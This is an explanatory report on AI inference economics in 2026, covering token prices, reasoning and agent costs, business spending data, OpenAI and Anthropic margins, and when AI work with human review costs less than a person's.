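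The frontier trends are based on only five to seven record-holders per test, so the exact rate is very uncertain, though the direction is easier to believe. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in December 2024, is an extreme case. Running it at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, cost about $3,000 per task.

Some of AI's progress seems to come from spending more. The same researchers measured how fast scores rose over time, both with and without holding the cost of the test constant. Among best-value models, holding cost constant reduced the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond by almost half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale, but reduced the gain on AIME only from 2.6 to 2.2. The researchers suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers and doesn't directly raise the cost of each run.

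List prices for top models have fallen more slowly. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 in December 2026, a less than fourfold drop. Du, using 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026, estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Flagship models show hardly any trend, and the fitted one explains only 3% of the variation. Du's method exaggerates the contrast because it defines a flagship as a model costing more than $5 per million input tokens, which excludes cheaper top models. But the pattern makes commercial sense, because when competitors can match a developer's old model cheaply, the developer releases a better one and charges a high price for it.

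### Where the extra tokens come from

Reasoning is one reason that tasks use more tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) examined 151 test runs by 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks, using prices from late May 2026. In runs with reasoning switched on, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost, and more than 99% in several runs by frontier models.

Reasoning makes up a smaller share of the output in ordinary work than in benchmarks. Many benchmark questions need only a short final answer, so nearly everything the model writes is reasoning. In the earlier example of the manager's 750-word summary on Fable, reasoning accounts for 12 of the 19 cents, or a little over 60%.

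Many models let the customer choose how much effort to spend on reasoning. Wani and colleagues scored each increase in effort by dividing the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the multiple of tokens generated. Working backwards from their scores gives the approximate number of extra tokens each increase took:

| Model and test | Change in effort | Tokens generated | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
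| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 (mathematics) | medium to extra high | 2.3 times | +2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | medium to extra high | 5.9 times | +1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench (programming) | medium to extra high | 3.3 times | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond (science) | high to extra high | 1.7 times | +0.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | high to maximum | 2.7 times | −1.7 points |

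The two declines are too small to prove that extra reasoning hurts performance, since 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond is three or four questions. But a firm that left GPT-5.2 on its highest effort for general-knowledge questions would have paid for almost six times as many tokens to get one or two more right answers in a hundred. Reasoning helped most on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as mathematics and programming, and least on questions that mainly required recalling a fact.

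All three researchers work at Lenovo, which sells servers, and part of their paper recommends running reasoning models on one's own hardware. That interest doesn't affect the token counts, most of which come from Artificial Analysis. The models in the paper are older than the ones on sale in December 2026, which may use their reasoning tokens better.

Agents add tokens in another way. Because they resend their whole history at each step, the input grows as the job goes on. If an agent starts with I tokens of instructions and adds G tokens to its history at every step, its total input over n steps is

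n × I + G × n(n − 1) ÷ 2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Take an agent that begins with 10,000 tokens, writes 2,000 more at each step and keeps them all. At Fable 5.2's prices, a 20-step job and a 40-step job compare like this:

| | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 580,000 | 1,960,000 |
| Output tokens | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Bill without caching | $6.24 | $18.88 |
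| Bill with caching | $2.09 | $4.28 |
| Average price per million tokens, with caching | $3.37 | $2.10 |

Without caching, doubling the length of the job triples the bill. With caching (and ignoring any fee for storing the cache), it roughly doubles.

The last row explains much of why bills rise while tokens get cheaper. The longer job costs twice as much as the shorter one, but its average price per token is 38% lower, even though Anthropic's list prices are the same for both. The average falls because most of the additional tokens are reread text, which is billed at a lower rate. A firm that moves from short chats to long agent jobs will therefore pay less per token but more in total, even if no provider cuts its prices.

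An agent's bill depends partly on whether it keeps its earlier reasoning. Wani and colleagues point out that if the provider hides the reasoning and drops it after each step, the customer pays for it only once. If the software passes it along, the model reads it again at every later step, and it takes up space that the agent needs for instructions and results.

Retries multiply all the costs above. If each attempt at a job succeeds half the time and attempts are independent, a firm pays for an average of two attempts per success. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% would cut the average to 1.25 attempts, saving more than a third at the same token price.

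Business data do not support the idea that growth on this scale comes from agents running unattended. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), written with the economist Ara Kharazian for the corporate card company Ramp, examines the days on which businesses use tokens. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its 6.5% share of card transactions. Software that worked around the clock would not slow down on Sundays. Employees still start most of the work, though a single request can now set off dozens of steps.

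### What businesses pay per token

According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the company sees the card and bill payments of more than 70,000 American businesses. It calculates an effective price by dividing what they spend on tokens by the number they use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from September 2026, put that price at 68 cents per million tokens, 41% below a peak of $1.15 in March.

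The price has kept falling. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in late October that the index was 48% below its late-February peak. Ramp by then put that peak at $1.22, which makes the October figure about 63 cents. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), dated 11 November, reported a further 21% drop in a month, so the price was probably near 50 cents. A separate index from the data company Silicon Data, which covers a wider range of models, fell from $2.07 in late May to under $1 in October.

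The level of Ramp's index is less certain than its direction. Another Ramp page gives an average of 72 cents for April, with GPT-5-nano at 7 cents, Claude Opus 4.6 at $1 and GPT-5.5 at $1.42. That average is hard to reconcile with the index's peak of $1.15 in March and its price of 68 cents in September, unless the two calculations cover different models or customers.

Providers cut their prices. OpenAI lowered the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. The effective price of OpenAI's tokens was 48 cents in early September, compared with 90 cents for Anthropic's. Customers also switched to cheaper models, and the share of tokens going to frontier models fell from 53% in early August to 45% a month later. Longer agent jobs also lowered the average token price. Chris Clark of OpenRouter,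 which passes requests to many models, told Phillips that cached tokens from these jobs help explain the decline. An index like Ramp's combines all three causes, so it does not measure how much cheaper a particular task has become.

For most of 2026, use grew faster than prices fell. OpenRouter's figures, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), compare one week in early January with one in mid-November:

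| | Change, January to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paid tokens | 44 times as many |
| Average price per token | 83% lower |
| Spending | 7.6 times as much |

Few individual firms' bills will have risen more than sevenfold, because OpenRouter's customers are not typical and some of the growth must come from new customers. But the mechanism is the same as for the invented firm at the start of this section, on a much larger scale.

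Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Total spending goes up only if use responds strongly enough. On OpenRouter the response has weakened. EconoTimes reports an elasticity, the percentage rise in use that goes with each 1% fall in price, of 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth. At 1, cheaper tokens leave spending where it was. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% and spending did not rise at all. (These figures can't show that lower prices caused the growth, since people would have found new uses for better models anyway.)

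Token spending by Ramp's customers also stayed flat in August and September while their use kept growing, which Kharazian told Phillips had not happened before. In October their AI spending rose by 1.65%, to a new peak. By late 2026, then, the average business's AI bill was no longer climbing quickly.

Averages are misleading here because 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee. Among the top 1%, the median was $10,200, up 9% in a month and above the $7,205 that Ramp had reported for August. Yet at the end of November Kharazian told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. The October rise and the slowdown could both be true if those firms' spending had been growing even faster before, but Ramp warns that its figures for this small group are volatile and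 that it revises them.

### Do falling prices catch up?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, disagree about how long high inference costs will last. Ord argues that much recent progress comes from having models generate more reasoning per task. Unlike training, this reasoning costs money every time the model is used, so on this view inference is a lasting burden, and the need for it may grow faster than its price falls. Denain replies that the cost of reaching any level of ability drops quickly, so a task that is too expensive for most buyers when a model can first do it soon becomes affordable.

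Denain and Ord disagree partly about which buyer to consider. Denain is right about a buyer who needs only a fixed level of performance, and Ord is right about one who insists on the record-holding model. Suppose a task costs $100 on today's best model. If the price of that level of performance falls fivefold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, the first buyer will pay $20 for the same task next year and $4 the year after. If the cost of using the record-holding model triples each year, the lowest rate those researchers found, the second buyer will pay $300 next year and $900 the year after.

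The evidence on fixed performance favours Denain, especially since the GPQA Diamond scores that were hardest to reach got cheaper fastest. But buyers have not stayed at a fixed level of performance, which supports Ord. Frontier models accounted for 69.5% of spending in Kharazian's October data, slightly more than in September, so most spending still goes to the models whose costs are rising.

But a threefold rise each year would increase the cost of that $100 task to $24,300 after five years. Few tasks are worth that, and buyers would settle for a cheaper model long before then. The flat spending of late summer suggests that many already have. Denain's argument looks stronger for ordinary office work, which doesn't get harder every year. Ord's applies better to research and difficult programming, where a better answer may be worth almost any price.

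### Uber's budget and other overspending stories

Uber had spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, which means it was spending at least three times as fast as planned. The overrun mainly reflects a bad forecast. A manager setting the budget in late 2025 would have had to predict how many engineers would start using coding agents and how many more tokens each job would use. Falling token prices would have helped little in predicting either.

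Uber's chief operating officer complained that AI costs were getting harder to justify, which raises the separate question of whether the company wasted the money. The doubt is serious because it comes from someone with access to the accounts, but it isn't a measurement of the return. A firm can fail to find a return because there isn't one or because it never tried to measure it.

Other stories lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Axios, citing The Verge, reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly because of the cost. By September, Roytburg's article listed the cancellation as an example of firms becoming careful with money, omitting both "most" and "partly". Microsoft also sells a rival coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, which gives it a reason to drop Claude Code unrelated to overspending.

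The unnamed client's half-billion-dollar Claude bill would be extreme. A company would need roughly 69,000 employees to spend $500 million in a month at the August rate for Ramp's top 1% of firms, about $7,200 per employee. A few very large companies could do it, perhaps with software agents running out of control.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, recommended that an engineer paid $500,000 use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. In October, Ramp's top 1% of firms were spending at an annual rate of about $122,000 per employee, roughly half of Huang's target, and the median firm was spending at a rate of less than $200.

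## Are frontier models sold for less than they cost to run?

Suppose an AI company takes in $100 from its customers. It spends $30 running models for those customers and another $35 running them for free users. It also spends $25 on staff, marketing and offices, and $60 on developing the next model. The company has $70 left after serving its paying customers and $35 left after serving everyone, but it loses $50 over the year.

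People who argue that AI companies sell at a loss may mean that the companies lose money on paid requests, free users or model development, and the difference matters to buyers. If paid requests lost money, every new customer would add to the loss, and the provider would have to raise prices or cut costs. If free users cause the loss, the provider can show them advertisements or give them less. If development causes it, the provider can spend less on new models while customers keep using the existing ones.

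### OpenAI's two margins

The invented company roughly resembles OpenAI in 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI's compute margin, an internal measure of the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from roughly 35% in January 2024 to about 52% at the end of that year and about 70% in October 2025. But OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, short of a 46% target, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which draws on internal documents that The Information obtained.

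Both figures can be right, because the compute margin leaves out free users. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, give the amounts needed to reconcile them:

| OpenAI in 2025 | Amount | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | |
| Running models for paying users | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Running models for all users | about $8.8 billion | 33% |

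The 66% figure is an average for the year, so it is consistent with a margin that rose from 52% to 70% by October. The $8.8 billion figure is calculated from the 33% margin, but The Information separately reported a total of more than $8 billion.

Free users therefore accounted for about half the cost of running the models. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users by the end of the year, most of them on the free version, so each free user cost OpenAI roughly $5 a year. Advertising would have to bring in about 40 cents a month per free user to cover that. OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to some users, and Sevilla and colleagues think these could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. The low end would cover less than half of what free use cost in 2025.

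Some free products cost far more per user. The same researchers roughly estimate that people made 330 million videos with OpenAI's Sora 2 app, and that these videos cost about $250 million to generate and probably earned little.

The gross margin fell in 2025 partly because OpenAI underestimated demand and had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. The figures come from leaks. OpenAI said it had not released the compute margin and declined to comment further (Bergen, 2025, *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*). The company was trying to raise up to $100 billion at the time, so a flattering number was useful to it. The 33% gross margin is much less flattering, but it is consistent with the compute margin.

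### GPT-5 and the cost of development

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, argue that each model earns back its development cost even while the company loses money. For example, if a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion above its running costs the following year, it has returned twice its development cost. But if the company spends $4 billion that year on a successor, its accounts show a $2 billion loss.

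Sevilla and colleagues tested this argument on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so they looked at everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Their estimates, revised in March 2026, run as follows:

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Running models for all users | −4.3 |
| **Left after running costs** | **1.8** |
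| Staff, excluding research and development | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| **Left before research and development** | **−0.1** |

The revenue figure assumes steady growth from just over $1 billion a month in July to about $1.7 billion in December. The researchers estimated the period's running cost by taking a share of the year's $8.8 billion in proportion to revenue, then adding $200 million for other equipment. They started from the reported gross margin of 33%, so their own figure of 30% is not independent evidence for it. The staff cost depends on a guess that 40% of pay goes to operations and the rest to research. After trying many combinations of assumptions, they put the operating margin before research at −5%, with a 90% interval from −30% to 10%. These estimates exclude the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly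 pays Microsoft, which would add $1.2 billion in costs.

They counted as development costs only what OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months between the release of o3 in April and the launch of GPT-5. That was around $5 billion, more than twice what was left after running costs. If GPT-5 had kept earning at the same monthly rate, it would have needed about 11 months to pay that back, even ignoring staff and marketing costs, but a successor replaced it after four.

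The researchers admit that their choice of those four months is arbitrary. Counting the earlier research that went into GPT-5 would make the result worse, and excluding the part of the $5 billion that helped later models would make it better. But short lives are a general problem for frontier models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A developer that stopped spending on new models would save a lot of money but might lose most of its sales within a year.

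On this estimate, Altman and Amodei's argument fails for GPT-5, although paid use of the model was almost certainly profitable. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but its conclusion is less favourable to OpenAI than Altman's account.

OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 follow the same pattern. Early in the year, it expected revenue of $30 billion and training costs of $32 billion. It also expected gross margins of 52% to 67% later on. A 52% margin on $30 billion of revenue would leave less than $16 billion to cover training.

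### Anthropic's accounts

Better evidence came in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public share sale. It added unaudited third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. The table combines those results with earlier figures from the filing. The first-quarter compute and operating figures were calculated by subtraction from totals for longer periods.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
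|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic's compute costs cover more than serving customers, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology companies. Most of the rest presumably goes to developing new models. Subtracting all compute costs from revenue therefore gives the minimum Anthropic keeps after paying for the computing its customers use, rather than its gross margin. Even if customers' requests had used all $9.9 billion of compute in the third quarter, Anthropic would have kept 42% of its revenue. The same calculation gives 52% for the second quarter.

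How much higher is uncertain. Palazzolo's article for The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, has a much larger number in its headline. But a margin of 85% is possible only on a narrow measure that excludes most compute costs, which took 48% of revenue even in Anthropic's best quarter.

A year earlier, the same test couldn't have shown an outsider whether paid requests were profitable. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. Paid requests might have been profitable even then, if the compute used for development accounted for the shortfall.

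Anthropic's third-quarter loss had two main causes. The company bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term agreements, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If that capacity had cost 11% less, the loss would have disappeared. Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

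Anthropic prefers an adjusted operating margin, which was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, explains that this measure leaves out stock-based pay as well as the donations. Leaving out stock-based pay makes the result look better than it is, because shares given to staff dilute other shareholders' stakes.

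Most of Anthropic's reported loss has nothing to do with the cost of answering requests. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which $94 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing as the company became more valuable.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the filing. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, calls Anthropic "a bank with a money-losing AI side gig", because its $1.1 billion of interest income in the first half of the year was larger than its operating loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow over the same six months. All of the operating loss came from the first quarter, when revenue was less than half the second quarter's. Cash flow can be positive in a loss-making period because some costs, such as stock-based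 pay, use no cash.

Anthropic was close to breaking even in the first nine months of 2026, with development costs included. Its operating loss was $1.26 billion, about 4% of its $33.2 billion revenue. The fourth quarter doesn't end until 31 December, but Sacra estimates that revenue had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October, or $20 billion a quarter.

### How flat subscriptions lose money

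Even with a healthy average margin, a company can lose money on some customers. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the company-wide totals don't show whether those subscriptions were profitable.

A subscriber pays the same fee however much of the allowance they use. Consider developers on a $200 monthly plan who give Fable 5.2 the 40-step agent job from the previous section, which costs $4.28 with caching at that model's December 2026 list prices. Assume that each dollar of use at list prices costs the provider 30 cents, as a 70% compute margin would suggest, and that the plan's limits allow this much work. Over 21 working days, the provider's results are:

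| Jobs per day | Use at list prices | Cost to the provider | Left from the $200 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $180 | $54 | $146 |
| 5 | $449 | $135 | $65 |
| 10 | $899 | $270 | −$70 |
| 20 | $1,798 | $539 | −$339 |

At a running cost of 30% of list price, the provider starts losing money on a $200 monthly subscription when use at list prices passes $667. It loses $70 a month on a subscriber whose use would cost $899 at list prices, far less than the $699 difference between that figure and the fee. The profit on one subscriber who runs two jobs a day covers the losses on two who run ten.

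The plan covers its costs as long as light users outnumber heavy ones by enough. Agents make that balance harder to maintain because one person can leave several working all afternoon, while someone typing questions into a chatbot runs out of time and patience. If everyone on the plan ran ten jobs a day, the provider would have to charge at least $270 or allow less use.

Providers have mostly allowed less use or charged for the excess. The weekly limits on Anthropic's plans and OpenAI's autumn cut to its $200 allowance cap the loss from any one subscriber. Anthropic also charges by the amount used for the work most likely to be expensive. In 2026 its self-service Enterprise plan costs $20 a month per person for access, billed annually, plus all use at the token rates developers pay. Claude Managed Agents, which runs long agent jobs, costs 8 cents per hour of activity on top of the tokens.

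These limits and charges have raised the price for heavy users without changing the advertised fee. A developer whose allowance is halved pays twice as much per job. The most credible version of the warning that cheap AI will not last is that prices will rise in this way, and for some subscribers they already have.

### Do prices have to rise?

A stronger version of the warning is that investors are funding temporarily low prices for everyone, and that when they lose patience, prices will jump and much of the demand will disappear. In *Exit Liquidity*, Ed Zitron (2026), a newsletter writer and one of the industry's harshest critics, calls the effect of generative AI on the world economy dubious and expects OpenAI eventually to "kill" Oracle, one of its computing suppliers.

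Critics can point to OpenAI's own forecasts. The company expected to spend $25 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, with a total shortfall of $218 billion over the four years to 2029, before turning cash-flow positive in 2030. To close the 2026 gap through prices alone, OpenAI would have had to raise them by about 83% without losing any customers. Anthropic could have erased its third-quarter operating loss with a price increase of a little over 3%.

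But Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of that in the 12 months to September 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That averages $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue. Tully found that, in a group of large computing deals, Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the contracts by value. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave, and that a slowdown in demand would squeeze its margins.

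The laboratories reply that growth will cover these costs and that serving models will get cheaper. Anthropic says dedicated data centres will let it replace expensive short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. OpenAI's forecast of higher gross margins depends on similar savings, though the company missed its 2025 margin target by 13 percentage points. Sevilla and colleagues add that investors often tolerate years of losses from fast-growing companies. Uber, for example, lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023.

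The critics are right that these companies could fail to earn back what they have spent, but prices wouldn't necessarily rise as a result. If demand disappoints, Anthropic will still owe the money for its data centres, and it will be better off selling spare capacity cheaply than leaving it idle. Rivals in the same position would do the same, and the excess capacity would push prices down. Investors and lenders would bear most of the loss. Customers could still buy open-weight models, whose prices only have to cover the cost of serving them.

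A company that needs higher prices may be unable to charge them. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating." Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, slightly more than its operating loss for the third quarter. Anthropic was short of computing capacity at the time, which is normally when a seller can most easily charge more.

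Prices could still go up for other reasons. If computing stays scarce, providers may ration it by price, especially for their best models. If several laboratories drop out, the remaining ones will have more power over their customers, and Sevilla and colleagues expect that markets with few sellers could be very profitable. In both cases prices would rise because buyers had few alternatives, not because providers had been selling below cost.

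### What if prices doubled?

A doubling is a useful test, since it is a little more than OpenAI would have needed to balance its forecast for 2026. Under the break-even rule, the working time that a tool must save is proportional to its price. With an hour of work again costing $60, and checking time left aside:

| Monthly bill now | Time to save now | Time to save at double the price |
|---|---|---|
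| $20 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| $200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| $10,200 | 170 hours | 340 hours |

If prices doubled, a $20 plan would have to save 40 minutes a month, or two minutes per working day, so someone who uses it every day would have little reason to reconsider. A plan that cost $400 after the increase would have to save about 20 minutes a day, which is reasonable for a programmer but too much for someone who mainly uses it to draft emails. The last row shows the October median among the top 1% of firms in Ramp's data. At twice that price, AI would have to do the work of more than two extra full-time people for each employee, and many of those firms would cut back.

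A rise in token prices matters more when tokens make up more of a job's full cost. In Bellio's example of 100 software bugs, the tokens cost $30 and human review costs $2,000 at the assumed rate. Doubling token prices raises the total by 1.5%, too little to justify cancelling the project. When an agent works for hours with little supervision, tokens are nearly all of the cost, so doubling their price almost doubles the total.

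A price rise also rules out the least valuable uses first. The invented employee in the opening section gained $900 of time from the first $200 of monthly spending and only $120 from the next $300. If prices doubled, the first portion of use would cost $400 and still be worth $900. The next portion would cost $600, but it wasn't worth buying even at $300. The firm would still do best to buy only the first portion, although its net gain would fall from $700 to $500 a month.

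Buyers could also wait or switch. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling at least fivefold a year on the science and mathematics tests that Gundlach and colleagues studied. If that continued, a buyer who didn't need the newest model could be paying the old price again in about five months.

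## When does an AI finish a task for less than a person would?

An AI's output may not be usable, so someone has to check it and, if it is no good, the work has to be redone. A task with a $5 token bill can therefore end up costing more than paying a person $300 to do it. Whether the AI is cheaper depends mostly on how often it succeeds and on the verification cost, which is the cost of the human time needed to check and correct its output.

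### The AI-first rule

Suppose a firm gives every task of a certain kind to an AI first. A worker checks the result, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task by hand. Let c be the AI bill for one attempt, r the hours of checking, p the share of attempts that succeed, w the cost of an hour of the worker's time and H the hours the task takes by hand. The firm always pays for the attempt and the check, and it pays for the manual work whenever the AI fails. The average cost of a task is

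c + wr + (1 − p)wH.

Without the AI, the task costs wH. The AI-first method is cheaper when

c + wr < pwH.

The left side is the cost of trying the AI, and the right side is the average cost of the manual work it saves. Dividing both sides by wH gives the success rate above which trying the AI saves money.

If a worker's time costs $60 an hour, a five-hour task costs $300 by hand. If the AI bill is $5 and the worker spends half an hour checking the result, each attempt costs $35, and the AI has to succeed about 12% of the time to break even. If checking takes two hours, each attempt costs $125, and the AI has to succeed about 42% of the time. Even if the AI were free, it would still have to succeed 40% of the time.

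A failed attempt may still save some work. In the example with two hours of checking, an AI that succeeds 30% of the time saves $90 of work on average, less than the $125 it costs to try. But if each failed draft saves the worker a quarter of the job, the average saving rises to $142.50, more than the cost of trying. The required success rate also depends on the checker's wage. If only a senior colleague whose time costs $120 an hour can judge the result, half an hour of checking costs $60, and the required success rate rises from 12% to 22%.

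### Errors that get past the checker

The rule so far assumes that the checker catches every bad result. To drop that assumption, let p be the share of results that the checker accepts, e the share of all results that are wrong but accepted anyway, and L the average loss from such an error. The AI-first method then pays when

c + wr + eL < pwH.

In the five-hour task with half an hour of checking, suppose the checker accepts 80% of results, and 2% of all results are wrong but accepted. The saving depends heavily on what an error costs:

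| Loss from each uncaught error | Average saving per task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $205 |
| $500 | $195 |
| $10,000 | $5 |
| $50,000 | −$795 |

People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of their errors. If the worker makes the same kind of error in a share h of tasks done by hand, the right side of the rule becomes p(wH + hL). With $50,000 errors and a human error rate of 2%, the AI-first method saves $5 per task. With a human error rate of 1%, it loses $395 per task. When errors are this expensive, the hours saved hardly matter, and the choice depends on whether an AI with a human checker makes fewer mistakes than a person working alone.

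Expensive errors also justify more checking. An extra hour of checking costs $60, so if an error costs $50,000, the hour pays for itself if it lowers the rate of uncaught errors by 0.12 percentage points.

### Paying for a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a closely related way to compare models with each other and with people. Cost-of-pass is the average amount a buyer spends to get one correct answer:

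cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt is correct.

A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and is right half the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents. If it is never right, its cost-of-pass is infinite. Dividing both sides of the AI-first rule by p gives (c + wr) ÷ p < wH. The rule therefore compares the cost-of-pass, including the cost of checking, with the cost of paying a person to do the task.

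The researchers, who work at Stanford University, estimated that price from typical pay and the time an expert needs, and assumed that experts are almost always right. A problem from the AIME mathematics competition takes about 12 minutes, which costs up to $20 at a tutor's rates. A GPQA Diamond science question takes about 35 minutes of a specialist's time and costs $58. For each problem, they took the cheaper of the model and the expert, and then averaged. These are some of their results, for models released between May 2024 and January 2025:

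| Cheapest way to get a correct answer | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert alone | $20.00 | $58.00 |
| GPT-4o or the expert | $14.01 | $14.07 |
| OpenAI o1 or the expert | $2.85 | $8.07 |
| OpenAI o3-mini or the expert | $2.03 | $8.18 |

Most of the $2.03 is the expert's pay. One attempt by o3-mini at an AIME problem cost about 2 cents and was right 77% of the time, but an average of $2.03 implies that it failed all eight attempts on three of the 30 problems, each of which then needed a $20 expert. If every attempt had an independent 77% chance of success, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 130,000 problems. The failures were concentrated on particular problems, so when an AI has failed twice at a task, a third attempt is probably less likely to succeed than its average success rate suggests.

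Cost-of-pass leaves out the cost of checking answers, because a benchmark comes with an answer key, which a real buyer lacks. If a tutor paid $100 an hour needs three minutes to confirm each of o3-mini's solutions, the average cost of a correct answer on the AIME rises from under 3 cents to about $6.50. That is still a third of the expert's price, and nearly all of it pays for checking.

Cheaper models do little to reduce that part of the cost. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, halved about every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025. The cost of three minutes of a tutor's time stayed the same over that period.

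### GDPval and the cost of expert review

OpenAI tested models on office work and measured how long it took to check the models' work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. A typical task includes reference files, requires a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, and takes an expert about seven hours.

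The main results come from 220 of the tasks. For each task, experts in the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled results, one of them by a human professional, and ranked the results. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, which limits how precise any score can be.

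The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. The researchers could estimate costs only for OpenAI's own models. On average a task took a professional 404 minutes, worth $361 at typical wages, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86. They then worked out how many times cheaper each model made the work under three policies:

| Model | Success rate | No review, every result used | One attempt, then a person | Retry until a result is good enough |
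|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times | 0.90 times | 0.53 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 times | 1.06 times | 1.22 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times | 1.13 times | 1.47 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times | 1.18 times | 1.63 times |

The "one attempt, then a person" column uses the AI-first rule. Because a review costs $86 and the work costs $361, a model has to succeed more than about 24% of the time to save money. GPT-4o succeeds less often than that, so using it raises the average cost. GPT-5 lowers the average cost from $361 to about $307, which is far less than a 474-fold saving. GPT-5 also finished its attempts 90 times faster than the professionals, but with review and repairs included, the work got done only 1.12 times faster with one attempt and 1.39 times faster with retries.

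Retrying helps with GPT-5 because each attempt costs about $87 and saves $141 of work on average. It doesn't help with GPT-4o, because each attempt costs almost as much to review but saves only $45. The retry column assumes that a model is as likely to succeed on its fifth attempt at a task as on its first. o3-mini's results on the AIME cast doubt on that assumption. OpenAI's team notes that the column can also understate the benefit of retrying, because a user who improves the instructions after each failure should get better results and review them faster.

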